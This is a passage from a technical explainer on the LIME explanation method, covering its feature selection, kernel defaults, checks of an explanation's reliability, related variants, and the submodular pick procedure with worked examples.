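LIME then discards the Lasso's coefficients, which the penalty makes too small, and fits the K words again by weighted least squares. In the "Not bad" example with K = 1 and σ = 1, "not" enters first, and its coefficient is only 0.1 when "bad" is about to enter. Fitting "not" alone by least squares gives 0.566, with an intercept of 0.173. The surrogate then predicts 0.739 for the full review instead of 0.864, so leaving out "bad" makes the fit worse at the input itself.

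The library's version of K-Lasso runs an ordinary Lasso on transformed data. It subtracts the weighted average from each column and from the outputs, then multiplies each row by the square root of its sample weight. Squaring the errors restores the full weights, so the Lasso minimises the weighted squared loss plus its penalty. The code then checks the models along the Lasso path, starting from the lowest penalty, and stops at the first one with K features or fewer. If several features enter the model at once, the explanation can have fewer than K.

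K-Lasso does not always find the best set of K features. A word missing from the explanation may still affect the prediction, since the limit of K words can exclude it when K other words improve the fit more.

### What the library does by default

According to its documentation, the LIME library's default "auto" setting chooses between two feature selection methods, neither of which is K-Lasso. For K up to 6, it uses forward selection, which starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the weighted fit. With 100 words and K = 6, this takes 585 fits, while trying every set of six words would take 1.19 billion. For larger K, the library fits all the features once with a small ridge penalty of 0.01 and keeps the K features whose coefficient times input value is largest in absolute value. In both cases, it then refits the selected features using ridge regression with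 λ = 1.

| Default | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Cosine | Cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width σ | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Limit K | 10 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Final ridge penalty λ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hardly any image has 100,000 super-pixels, so in practice an image explanation includes them all. The user can then choose how many to display.

The library's kernel also differs from the published one, because it takes the square root of the published formula. The source code reproduced on uithub shows this for text and images, and the copy in Hugging Face's *lime tabular* shows it for tables. The square root of exp(−D²/σ²) is exp(−D²/2σ²), so the library's kernel with width σ is the published kernel with width 1.41σ. A sample one width away has a weight of 0.61 instead of 0.37. In the "Not bad" example, the library's kernel with σ = 1 would give coefficients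 of 0.511 and 0.411 instead of 0.566 and 0.466, before any penalty.

A width copied from a paper into the library can give different weights, because later papers often omit the square root from the formula, as *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* (Otto, Kurtz and Birbil, 2025) does. For text, the cosine distance between vectors of 0s and 1s is never more than 1, so a width of 25 can make distant texts count for less only if the code first multiplies the distances by a large number. A user should check how the installed version scales the distances before changing the width for text.

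For images, the default kernel does little to favour samples close to the original. A picture with half its super-pixels covered has a cosine distance of 0.29 from the original and a weight of 0.50. Nearly all samples of a picture with 50 super-pixels have weights between 0.28 and 0.73, so even after weighting, the explanation mostly describes half-covered pictures.

For the same width of 0.25, Tan and colleagues calculate a very different weight, around 10⁻⁷⁰, for a picture with 10 of its 20 super-pixels covered. Their formula counts the covered super-pixels, while the library's default uses cosine distance. Their argument that the penalty dominates is sound for the kernel they analyse, but the calculation does not apply to the library's default. With 1,000 samples and the default's weights of around 0.5, a penalty of 1 would shrink the coefficients by only about 1%.

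Weights vary least for tables. With quartile ranges, D² is the number of features whose sampled value is in a different range from the explained input's value. The default width grows with the square root of the number of columns, which cancels the growth in distance. As a result, a sample in which every feature has changed range has a weight of 0.41, whether the table has five columns or 500. A typical sample, with three-quarters of its features changed, has a weight of 0.51. So at the default settings, explaining the prediction for a loan applicant is close to comparing her with the whole range of applicants, with only somewhat more weight on those who resemble her.

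A user can choose a narrower kernel, but the sampler produces few samples close enough to the input to get much weight under it. With ten numeric features, reducing the kernel width from 0.75 to 0.25 times the square root of the number of columns lowers the weight of a completely changed sample from 0.41 to 0.0003, and the total weight of 5,000 samples from about 2,600 to about 24. The ridge penalty of 1, which had almost no effect before, would then shrink the coefficients by about 14%. To avoid this, the user would have to lower the penalty or draw more samples near the input.

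## Checking whether one explanation can be relied on

LIME returns a list of weighted features even when the surrogate fits the black box poorly. Knab and colleagues sort LIME's reported faults into five kinds: poor locality, poor fidelity, poor interpretability, instability and inefficiency. Four checks test for poor locality, poor fidelity and instability: the weighted R² on the samples, repeated runs with different random seeds, a sweep over kernel widths, and a comparison on fresh points near the input. R² and the sweep need no further calls to the black box. LIME's sampling doesn't depend on the kernel width, so a user can refit the same samples and outputs at any width.

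### The weighted R² on the samples

R² compares the surrogate's errors with the variation in the black box's outputs:

R² = 1 − Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² / Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − m)²

Here m is the weighted mean of the outputs. An R² of 1 means the surrogate matches every sample, and 0 means it does no better than predicting m every time. In the "Not bad" example with σ = 1, the weighted squared errors add up to 0.018 and the weighted squared deviations from m add up to 0.215, so R² is 1 − 0.018/0.215 = 0.92. The LIME library calculates this score for each explanation.

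A low score means the surrogate failed to match the black box's predictions near the input. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest's predictions on a dataset of wines. For the two wines they plotted, the surrogate accounted for at most 60% of the variation at any width. The score does not identify the cause. The features may interact, the ranges may group together values that the black box treats differently, or the penalty may have shrunk the coefficients.

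A high R² is weaker evidence that an explanation is reliable than it seems. In the "Not bad" example, R² is 0.92, yet most of the coefficient of "bad" comes from its interaction with "not". R² values at different kernel widths are also not comparable. The same example has an R² of 0.84 with equal weights and 0.99 at σ = 0.5, because a narrow kernel gives almost no weight to the empty text, which the surrogate fits worst. If fewer samples have non-negligible weight than there are coefficients, a fit without a penalty can reach an R² close to 1 on any outputs, even random ones.

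### Repeated runs with different seeds

Two runs on the same input use different random samples, so their coefficients differ. If the coefficient of "slow" in a film review stays between −0.15 and −0.13 over ten runs, sampling noise hardly matters. If it varies between −0.20 and 0.05, even its sign is unreliable. The spread normally falls with the square root of the number of samples in each run, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

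Tan and colleagues ran this check on 100 ImageNet photographs, with ten seeds for each and ResNet18, an image classifier, as one of the black boxes. They compared the 20 highest-weighted super-pixels from each pair of runs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of super-pixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. At σ = 0.25 the index was about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples, so two runs shared about 11 of their 20 super-pixels. Two lists drawn at random from a picture with 40 super-pixels would share 10 on average.

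These figures apply to the kernel that Tan and colleagues analyse, not the library's default, so users of the library would need to measure the spread themselves.

Agreement between runs rules out little more than sampling noise, and anyone can get identical runs by fixing the random seed. Zafar and Khan's DLIME, which takes its samples from clustered training rows, is deterministic, but Tan and colleagues warn that its explanations may be poor local approximations.

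A surrogate can also be consistent and inaccurate. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, trained three kinds of neural network on each of six public datasets. They added slight noise to an input, explained both versions, and compared the five most important features. They also measured R² on samples that they had kept out of the fit. These are four of their 18 results for LIME:

| Dataset | Network | Agreement on the top five (Jaccard) | R² on held-out samples |
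|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | TabNet | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Credit default | TabTransformer | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Mushroom | TabTransformer | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Forest cover | Multilayer perceptron | 0.31 | 0.03 |

On the credit and mushroom data, LIME selected the same five features each time, even though its surrogate model left about 60% of the variation unexplained.

### A sweep over kernel widths

A sweep fits the surrogate at several kernel widths, for example from a quarter of the default to four times it. The explanation fails this check if features change sign or order between widths the user considers equally reasonable, or if the coefficients become zero at the smallest widths. With the wines, Gaudel and colleagues found that increasing the width σ from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features, and that every coefficient was zero at σ = 0.1.

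Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, tried a much smaller change in width. They trained a random forest on the German credit data, which has 1,000 loan applicants and 20 features, and set the width to the median distance between pairs of applicants. When they halved the width, 20% of LIME's coefficients changed sign. Some of those coefficients may have been so close to zero that they would also have changed sign in a second run at the same width. Refitting the same samples at both widths would isolate the effect of the width.

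If the coefficients barely move, the features probably interact little across the samples. But each width reweights the same samples, so the sweep cannot recover a difference that the sampler has already blurred. For example, income has no effect on the prediction for Omar, the 20-year-old loan applicant. If the four income ranges average 10, 27, 45 and 60 thousand, leaving the lowest range raises the prediction by 0.34 on average for applicants aged 21 and over. Only 12% of the samples in Omar's age range are under 21, so LIME's coefficient for his low income is about −0.30 with a very narrow kernel and −0.33 with equal weights. The coefficient changes almost not at all across the sweep, and with enough samples repeated runs agree as well, even though the true effect is zero.

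### Why there may be no good width

A narrow kernel keeps the explanation local but can leave almost no data to fit. The effective number of samples estimates how many equally weighted samples would be as informative as the weighted ones. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. Three samples with weights 1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as 1.44/1.02, or about 1.4.

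The table applies this to a picture with 20 super-pixels, using the original plus 1,000 random samples and the kernel that counts covered super-pixels. The second column gives what the weighted average number of covered super-pixels would be with unlimited samples.

| Kernel width σ | Covered super-pixels, weighted average | Total weight of the 1,000 samples | Effective number, with the original |
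|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 96 | 695 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 673 | 993 |

At σ = 1, the original picture has a weight of 1, which is more than all the other samples combined. The effective sample size is two, which is too small to determine 20 coefficients, and the ridge penalty of 1 is larger than the other samples' total weight, so the fit shrinks towards zero. At σ = 2, there is plenty of data, but it describes pictures with almost half of their super-pixels covered. A random sample has ten of the 20 super-pixels covered on average, so the kernel has little effect at this width.

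Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. With 2,048 samples per photograph, R² was close to zero at σ = 0.25, the default width for images, and at σ = 0.5, and the surrogate was nearly constant. Giving every sample the same weight made the explanations more stable. Removing the penalty instead helped only slightly, because so few samples had any weight that the equations barely determined the coefficients. At σ = 5, neither change made much difference.

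They also measured the distance in pixel values between LIME's samples and the original image. It was about 0.7 times the length of the original's pixel vector, roughly what blacking out half of a picture would give (√0.5 ≈ 0.71). A kernel only weights the samples LIME has drawn and cannot add closer ones, so it cannot make the explanation local on its own.

### Drawing samples at the right distance

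Tan and colleagues address this with GLIME-Binomial, which builds the kernel into the sampling. It draws samples with the biased coin from the two-word example instead of weighting them, so all 1,000 samples count equally. In their tests, it gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples.

"GLIME: General, Stable and Local LIME Explanation" describes GLIME-Binomial as converging exponentially faster than LIME, partly on the basis of two theorems about how many samples are enough for a given accuracy. This number grows with 2^(8d) for LIME, where d is the number of super-pixels, and with d^5 for GLIME-Binomial. The theorems don't show how many samples are necessary, so they do not prove that LIME needs that many. The paper's experiments are better evidence that LIME converges more slowly.

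GLIME-Binomial fixes the instability, but the user still has to choose the width, and the method still covers super-pixels with a fill colour that can affect the result. A variant, GLIME-Gauss, avoids the fill by adding random noise to the original picture. Its coefficients then describe how the black box responds to slight changes in the pixels rather than to a missing part.

Gaudel and colleagues similarly argue that LIME fails at small widths because it uses the width only to weight samples after generating them, and because its samples are made of 0s and 1s, so no sample lies between the input and a version that lacks a whole part. Narrowing the kernel therefore leaves only the input. Their method, s-LIME, draws each entry of the vector uniformly between 1 − σ and 1. For a picture with σ = 0.1, every super-pixel keeps between 90% and 100% of its brightness. For a table, s-LIME adds normally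 distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each value. All samples have equal weight, so a smaller σ brings them closer to the input without discarding any.

As σ approaches zero, the coefficients of s-LIME approach the gradient of the black box, which is the rate at which the output changes as each part begins to fade. LIME's coefficients approach the effect of removing each part. The two limits can be very different. If a classifier's output stays at 0.99 until a patch has faded by 80% and then drops to 0.10, the gradient for that patch is zero, but the effect of removing it is 0.89.

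Gaudel and colleagues tested LIME and s-LIME on models whose important features they knew. For logistic regression on Compas, a dataset about reoffending, s-LIME recovered 100% of the important features on average and LIME recovered 52%. On a diabetes dataset, s-LIME recovered 100% and LIME 88%. For decision trees the methods were about equal, at 66% and 65% on Compas and 95% and 94% on diabetes. A tree's output changes only in steps, so with a small σ all the coefficients of s-LIME are zero. Random forests have the same problem. s-LIME is also undefined for text, because a word can't be partly removed.

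The kernel width σ still has to be chosen for each input. On one neural network, the best values for three inputs were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. Gaudel and colleagues suggest choosing the width with the highest R², because in their tests that width also made the important features easiest to recover. But R² rose as the kernel narrowed in the "Not bad" example, so it would be safer to compare widths on one fixed set of fresh points.

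### What the coefficients converge to

Taking more samples removes the noise from LIME's coefficients, but the values they converge to may still mislead. *Explaining the Explainer*, by Damien Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg, derives these values for a linear black box. According to Amoukou and Brunel's summary, the coefficients are proportional to the partial derivatives, which measure the effect of a small change in each feature, but the coefficient of an important feature can become zero when a parameter of LIME changes. Gaudel and colleagues add that the factor of proportionality depends on the input, the kernel width and the samples. The size of a coefficient therefore may not match the size of the feature's effect.

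An invented example shows how a coefficient can be zero. A model predicts repayment as 0.2 plus 0.01 per thousand of income. The applicant earns 50 thousand, which is in the third of four income ranges. For simplicity, suppose each range has one sample, with incomes of 10, 27, 45 and 60 thousand, and the kernel measures distance in income. The surrogate receives 1 for the sample in the applicant's range and 0 for the others, so its coefficient is the prediction at 45 thousand minus the weighted average prediction at the other three incomes.

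| Kernel width (thousands) | Weighted average of the other incomes | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 32.3 | +0.13 |
| 27.5 | 45.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 59.6 | −0.15 |

With a wide kernel, the two lower incomes pull the average of the others below 45 thousand. A narrow kernel puts nearly all the weight on 60 thousand, which is closest to the applicant. At a width in between, 27.5 thousand, the differences cancel, and LIME would give no weight to the only feature that the model uses. That width doesn't look unreasonable, and repeated runs would all give a weight near zero.

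The library's default kernel counts changed ranges instead of measuring income, so the coefficient here would be 0.13 at every width. But if the top range averaged 98 thousand instead of 60 thousand, the other three incomes would average exactly 45 thousand, and the coefficient would by coincidence be zero at every width. Trying other widths would not reveal this, but a different set of ranges probably would.

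### Fresh points near the input

Testing the surrogate in the region the user cares about requires a new set of points. The user decides which changes keep an input near the original, draws a few hundred new inputs within that limit, and compares the surrogate's predictions with the black box's. R² can fall below zero on these inputs, which means that a constant would have predicted the black box's output better.

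Calculating both R² and the average error helps, because either one alone can hide a failure. Suppose the black box's outputs near an input vary by only 0.05 around their mean. A surrogate that always predicts the mean has a small error, but its R² is zero and it contains no information about any feature. Tan and colleagues score a surrogate on fresh points by 1/(1 + the mean squared error). A poor surrogate can get a score that looks high on that scale, since one that is wrong by 0.5 at every point still gets 0.8.

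The radius needs as much thought as the kernel width and is a separate setting. When Tan and colleagues varied the radius, the fit was usually best at radii larger than the sampler's σ. When features are divided into ranges, a small radius may test nothing. If all the fresh points near Omar have incomes below 20 thousand, the surrogate receives the same 1 for income each time. A more useful test keeps Omar's age at 20 and changes his income to 27, 45 and 60 thousand. The surrogate predicts a rise of about 0.3, but the loan model returns 0.80 every time. These three calls to the black box reveal an error that repeated runs and a width sweep missed.

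Khadka and colleagues compare their method, ABLE, with LIME and three of its variants on held-out points. ABLE makes 150 slightly altered copies of the input. For each copy, it searches for a small change that flips the predicted class, then for another that flips it back. ABLE fits a logistic regression to the resulting pairs of points, which lie on either side of the decision boundary. Across the 18 combinations of dataset and network, ABLE's average R² was between 0.83 and 0.91, depending on how it searched for the changes. The average was 0.50 for both LIME and its variant GLIME.

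The gap overstates ABLE's advantage because each method was tested on points from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's test points were within 0.2 standard deviations of the input, where a network is often close to linear, while LIME's were spread as widely as its samples. A fair test would score all the methods on the same points.

Three of ABLE's four versions also need the network's gradients, so they cannot explain a true black box. The version that uses only inputs and outputs had an average R² of 0.83. Its average Jaccard index under slight noise was 0.901, compared with 0.903 for GLIME and 0.878 for LIME. It took 2 to 4 seconds per explanation, while LIME took 0.1 to 0.2.

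ABLE addresses the problem of fitting a surrogate when all the samples fall on one side of the decision boundary. It suits someone who wants to know what would change the decision. But for an applicant with a predicted probability of 0.95, the nearest boundary may be far away, and the features that matter there may not be the ones behind the 0.95.

### Credit for features that play no part

Amoukou and Brunel tested whether LIME correctly identifies the features a model uses for a given input. One of their models has six independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. If X₆ is zero or less, the output is X₁ + X₂. Otherwise, it is X₃ + X₄. Leaving X₆ aside, they checked whether the two features with the largest LIME weights were the two in the sum. LIME was right 53% of the time over 50 runs at its default settings. A global method, which ranks features once for the whole dataset,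 scored 50%. On two more complicated models, LIME scored 43% and 44%.

The default kernel width explains much of this. For six columns it is 1.84, and at that width only about 52% of the weighted samples are on the same side of the switch as the input, so LIME averages the two formulas almost equally. Narrowing the kernel to 0.6 would raise the share to 71% but leave about 290 effective samples out of 5,000, and narrowing it to 0.4 would raise the share to 92% but leave about 6. The experiment is strong evidence against using the defaults on models that switch between rules, but it does not rule out a narrower kernel with either many more samples or a sampler that stays close to the input.

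Their own method, R-LOCO, corrects the error of crediting features that are inactive near the input. For every data point, it estimates how much worse the prediction would be without each feature. It then groups points with similar results and uses each group's averages as the shared explanation for its members. On the same three models, it scored 97%, 86% and 67%.

Two applicants in one group get the same explanation even if their circumstances differ, and the averages show how important a feature is but not whether it raises or lowers the output. In an example from Amoukou and Brunel, the output is X₂ when X₁ is positive and −X₂ when X₁ is negative. The importances are the same on both sides, so the method cannot separate the two groups, even though X₂ has opposite effects in them. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding signed differences to the data used for grouping.

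A different kind of false credit passes all four checks. Suppose a clinic weighs its patients dressed, and a model takes the scale reading and the weight of the clothes as inputs. It subtracts one from the other to get body weight, from which it predicts the risk of a disease. LIME gives the weight of the clothes a negative coefficient as large as the positive one for the scale reading. The surrogate matches the model exactly, at every kernel width and in every run. But the weight of the clothes has no connection with the disease, so a reader would be wrong to take its coefficient as a medical clue. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, because the model uses it only to cancel noise in another feature.

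*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes a correction called PatternLocal. It uses a surrogate such as LIME's and real data points near the input. For each feature, it calculates the covariance with the surrogate's output, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together, and divides it by the variance of that output. In the clinic example, the surrogate's output is body weight. The scale reading rises by one kilogram for each kilogram of body weight, so its value is 1. The clothes vary independently of body weight, so their value is 0.

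Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images of simple shapes in noise, where they knew which pixels contained the shape. It did better than the other explanation methods when two shapes had to be read together and when the shapes moved and rotated. When the shapes moved and the noise was spatially correlated, two edge-detection filters did as well or better. The filters don't use the classifier, so a method can evidently score well on this benchmark by finding outlines rather than explaining the model. The researchers also tuned every method's settings against the known answers on separate images, which is impossible when nobody knows the right explanation.

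PatternLocal needs representative training data near each input, and the inputs must line up with one another, so it suits brain scans but not holiday photographs. It also serves a different purpose from LIME. A zero for the clothes is more useful to a doctor looking for signs of the disease. An engineer who needs to know what happens if staff stop recording the clothes correctly needs LIME's negative coefficient, because the model's predictions will change.

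## Choosing a set of inputs to represent the model

Even a reliable explanation covers only one prediction, so someone who wants to judge a whole model has to read several. Ribeiro and colleagues use B, the budget, for the number of explanations a person is willing to read. They call the task of choosing which B inputs to show the "pick step". Some software helps people make this choice by browsing the data and the predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the choice should take the explanations into account, because raw data is not enough to understand predictions.

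Submodular pick looks for a few inputs whose explanations together contain as many of the important features as possible. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of ways to explain language models, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) class it as a global explanation that shows which examples represent the model. How well the chosen inputs represent the model depends on which features the method counts as important.

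### The explanation matrix

The procedure starts by running LIME on every candidate input, such as every post in a held-out set. The weights go into the explanation matrix W, which has one row per candidate and one column per interpretable feature (for text, a word). The entry W_ij is the absolute value of feature j's weight in explanation i. In the row for the newsgroups post from Ribeiro's blog, the column for "Host" would contain 0.14 and the column for "NNTP" 0.12. A word gets a 0 if the post lacks it or if LIME left it out to stay within the limit of K words.

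Absolute values prevent positive and negative weights from cancelling. If "not" had a weight of 0.3 in one review and −0.3 in another, the signed weights would add up to 0, as if the word had no influence. But taking absolute values also removes the direction of each effect from W.

The next step is to calculate the global importance of each feature, which is the square root of its column's sum:

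I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

The feature coverage of a set V of chosen inputs is then the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

c(V, W, I) = Σ_j I_j · 1[W_ij > 0 for at least one i in V]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. An explanation covers a word if it gives the word any non-zero weight, so a weight of 0.001 for "Posting" counts as much as a weight of 0.3. A second explanation with the same word doesn't increase the coverage from that word.

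Submodular pick starts with an empty set. It calculates how much each candidate input would increase the coverage, adds the one with the largest increase, and repeats this until the set contains B inputs. This algorithm is greedy, meaning that it always takes the best next step.

### A worked example

Suppose LIME has explained five film reviews, and five different words appear in the explanations. To keep the arithmetic simple, every weight is 1 or 0, as in a similar example by Ribeiro and colleagues.

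| Review | "ending" | "boring" | "plot" | "moving" | "music" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Column sum | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Global importance I_j | 1 | 1.732 | 1.414 | 1 | 1 |

At the start, the gain of a review is the total importance of the words in its explanation. For review B, this is 1.732 + 1.414 = 3.146. Here are the gains at each step:

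| Review | Gain with nothing chosen | Gain after choosing B | Gain after choosing B and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.732 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3.146 | (chosen) | (chosen) |
| C | 1.414 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1.732 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 2 | (chosen) |
| Coverage after the pick | 3.146 | 5.146 | 6.146 |

Review B has the largest gain, so it is the first pick. Reviews C and D now add nothing, because B's explanation already contains their only words. Review A started with the second-largest gain, but most of that gain came from "boring", and only "ending" is still new. Review E shares no words with B, so it keeps its full gain of 2 and becomes the second pick.

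With a budget of two, the procedure stops here. Reviews B and E cover 5.146 of the total importance of 6.146, or 84%, and miss only the word "ending". With a budget of three, the procedure would also pick review A.

Because a larger budget never changes the earlier picks, a user can read the explanations in order of selection and stop when the next gain seems too small to be worth the time.

### What the square root does

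Ribeiro and colleagues want features that explain many different inputs to have higher importance, but they don't say why they take a square root. The square root reduces the difference in importance between common and rare features. A word with a weight of 1 in 100 explanations has an importance of 10, and a word with a weight of 1 in nine explanations has an importance of 3. An explanation with four such rare words would add 12 to the coverage, more than the common word adds. Without the square root, the common word would add 100 and the four rare words 36.

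The square root also limits the influence of duplicates. If a dataset contains 300 nearly identical posts, the importance of their words is about 17 times what it would be with one such post, instead of 300 times.

The square root in the importance score does not favour features that appear in many explanations over features with a large weight in a few, because LIME applies it only to the total of a feature's absolute weights. A weight of 0.9 in one explanation and a weight of 0.1 in each of nine explanations both give an importance of about 0.95.

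A drawback is that tiny weights count for more. A word with a weight of 0.01 in a single explanation has an importance of 0.1. Ten such words add as much to the coverage as one word with a weight of 0.1 in ten explanations, even though their total weight is only a tenth as large. Weights that small may be sampling noise. A noisy explanation can contain odd words that appear in no other explanation, which makes it more likely to be picked. It is therefore worth checking that repeated runs of LIME agree before selecting anything.

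### Why the gains shrink

The method's name comes from a property called submodularity, which means that gains diminish. Scarlett (2024), in *CS5275 Lecture 5*, defines it for a function f that assigns a number to every set. Take a set S, a larger set T that contains all of S, and an element e that is in neither. The function is submodular if, for every such choice:

f(S ∪ {e}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {e}) − f(T)

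The symbol ∪ joins two sets. The left side is the gain from adding e to the smaller set, and the right side is the gain from adding it to the larger one.

Feature coverage has this property. The gain from adding an input is the total importance of the features in its explanation that appear in none of the chosen explanations. T contains every explanation in S, so any feature missing from T is also missing from S. Every feature that counts toward the gain for T therefore also counts toward the gain for S. No importance is negative, so the gain for T can't be larger than the gain for S. In the example, adding review A gains 2.732 when the set is empty but only 1 when the set contains B.

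The proof also shows that adding an input never lowers the coverage. This second property is called monotonicity. Both properties would hold for any formula that gives every feature an importance of zero or more, so neither depends on the square root.

### The 63% guarantee

Calculating the coverage of every possible set would find the best one, but there are about 8.25 trillion ways to choose five inputs from 1,000. The greedy procedure needs only 4,990 calculations (1,000 + 999 + 998 + 997 + 996). The problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case exactly without the number of calculations growing extremely fast as the problem gets bigger.

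The greedy procedure is fast because it never reconsiders a pick, but this means it can miss the best set. Althoff (2025), in slides for a University of Washington course, illustrates this with three overlapping sets. A similar case can occur when picking two of three explanations. Suppose one contains "plot" and "cast", another "cast" and "music", and the third "music" and "ending", all with weights of 1. "Cast" and "music" each have an importance of 1.414, and the other two words each have an importance of 1. The greedy procedure first picks the explanation with "cast" and "music", because it has the largest gain, 2.83. Either of the others then adds 1, for a total of 3.83. Picking those other two instead would have covered all four words, for a total of 4.83.

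In that case, the greedy procedure reaches 79% of the best possible coverage. Submodularity ensures that it always reaches at least 63%. To see why, let c* be the highest coverage that any B candidates can achieve, and let the gap be c* minus the coverage so far.

1. Imagine adding all B of the best inputs to the current set, one at a time. The coverage would end at c* or higher, because adding inputs never lowers it. The B gains would therefore add up to at least the gap, so at least one of them would be as large as the gap divided by B.
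2. By submodularity, the input with that gain would add at least as much if it joined the current set immediately, before any of the others.
3. The greedy procedure takes the largest gain available, so its next pick also closes at least 1/B of the gap. At most a fraction 1 − 1/B of the gap remains.
4. The empty set has a coverage of 0, so the gap starts at c*. After B picks it is at most (1 − 1/B)^B · c*.

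The factor (1 − 1/B)^B is always below 1/e, which is about 0.37, so the greedy set has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. The guarantee is slightly higher for small budgets, at 75% for two picks, 67% for five and 65% for ten. *The greedy algorithm for monotone submodular maximization*, a 2015 blog post with the same proof, includes a later correction that the function must be non-negative. Feature coverage meets this condition.

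Scarlett notes that no algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the best possible value for submodular functions in general unless it evaluates the function an enormous number of times. But 63% is the worst case, and the greedy procedure often does much better. Reading more explanations also helps. By the argument behind the 63% guarantee, ten greedy picks cover at least 89% of what the best five would.

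A user can often get a better guarantee from the remaining gains. For a monotone submodular function, no set of B inputs can cover more than the current coverage plus the sum of the B largest remaining gains. In the film example, the coverage after two picks is 5.146 and the largest remaining gains are 1 and 0, so no pair can cover more than 6.146. The greedy pair therefore has at least 83.7% of the best possible coverage. Checking all ten pairs confirms that none covers more than the greedy pair.

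The guarantee applies only to feature coverage. It does not mean that the chosen inputs account for 63% of the model's behaviour, that they are typical of the data, that their predictions differ, or that their explanations are accurate. For example, LIME wrongly gives income a large weight for Omar, the 20-year-old loan applicant, and submodular pick would count that weight like any other.

Even the coverage can be low, because the guarantee only compares the greedy set with the best set of the same size. The explanations of 1,000 posts may contain thousands of different words, but five explanations with ten words each can contain at most 50. If the best five covered 20% of the total importance, the greedy five would be guaranteed to cover only about 13%.

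### The cost of explaining every candidate

Almost all the computing time goes into filling the matrix. The 4,990 coverage calculations are quick because they do not involve the black box, but the matrix for 1,000 candidates takes 1,000 runs of LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues reported under 3 seconds per explanation for their random forest and about 10 minutes for Inception, so 1,000 runs would take under 50 minutes for the random forest and about a week for Inception. The explanations do not depend on one another, so several machines can compute them in parallel.

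A variant called lazy greedy speeds up the selection without changing the result. Because gains never grow, a gain from an earlier step is an upper limit on the current one. In the film example, after the algorithm chooses review B, the limits are 2.732 for A, 2 for E, 1.732 for D and 1.414 for C. Lazy greedy starts with the highest limit and recalculates the gain of A, which is now 1. It then recalculates the gain of E, which is still 2. Neither C nor D can exceed that, so it chooses E without recalculating them. *The greedy algorithm for monotone submodular maximization* describes the speedups as usually enormous, but in submodular pick they affect only the selection, which was already fast. Someone who needs to save time has to explain fewer candidates, or use fewer samples and accept noisier weights.

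### The library's SubmodularPick class

The LIME library's documentation describes a class, SubmodularPick, that limits the number of candidates. By default, it draws 1,000 inputs at random, explains each with up to ten features, and returns five explanations. With 5,000 samples per explanation, this requires five million predictions from the black box. Users can change all these numbers or have the class explain the whole dataset.

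Drawing a random sample keeps the computation manageable, but the greedy procedure can't choose inputs outside the sample. Its guarantee is also relative only to the best set from that sample. If one input in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group, 1,000 random draws from a large dataset have a 37% chance of missing the group.

If the black box is slow, a user may have to use far fewer candidates, which can leave out even fairly common groups. Applicants under 21 make up 3% of the loan data, but a sample of 20 has a 54% chance of containing none of them. Without them, the selection would not show that the model has a separate rule for young applicants. A user who already suspects that a group matters can build a candidate list that includes it and have the class explain every input on the list.

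SubmodularPick saves the explanations of all the candidates, including those it does not choose, so trying a different budget or importance formula requires no further calls to the black box.

### Columns for tables and several classes

The library creates one column for each distinct feature name in the explanations. For a table with quartile ranges, the name includes the range, so "income of 20 thousand or less" and "income above 55 thousand" are separate columns. In the loan example, age and income have four columns each, and the guarantor has one for yes and one for no. Each explanation can fill only one column per feature, so covering all ten columns takes at least four explanations. With the ranges turned off, income has a single column, and every explanation that gives it any weight covers it. If the table has few features, one or two picks can then cover them all.

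Dividing a feature into ranges also increases its influence on the selection. Suppose income has a weight of 0.1 in each of 1,000 explanations. With a single column, its importance is √100 = 10. If income is divided into four equally common ranges, each range's column has a sum of 25 and an importance of 5, for a total of 20. With ten such ranges, the total is about 32. The same happens with categorical features, which have a column for each category. An applicant's profession could therefore get a high total importance partly because the form offers many professions.

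When there are several classes, SubmodularPick by default uses only the surrogate for the class to which the black box gives the highest probability for each input. A column can therefore combine weights for different classes. If the black box classifies posts by topic, "apple" might be evidence for computing in one post and for cooking in another. Choosing either post would cover the word, so the reader might never see its other role.

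Requesting several classes at once causes a more serious problem, because the library's code adds up a feature's signed weights over those classes before taking the absolute value. The class probabilities add up to 1, so anything that raises one must lower others by the same total amount. If "goal" has a weight of 0.30 for sport, −0.20 for politics and −0.10 for science, its entry in W is 0.

The weights of every feature cancel out if a user requests all the classes, even if there are only two, and their surrogates use the same features. The fit is linear in the outputs, so the surrogates add up to the surrogate of a constant output of 1, in which every weight is zero. W would then contain only zeros, apart from rounding errors, and the picks would be meaningless. Keeping the default of one class is safer, as is rebuilding W from the saved explanations with a separate column for each pair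 of feature and class.

### Why images lack comparable columns

Submodular pick requires each column to mean the same thing in every row. A column for the word "boring" does, but super-pixel number 7 may be a patch of sky in one photograph and a dog's ear in another, so the sum of column 7 would be meaningless.

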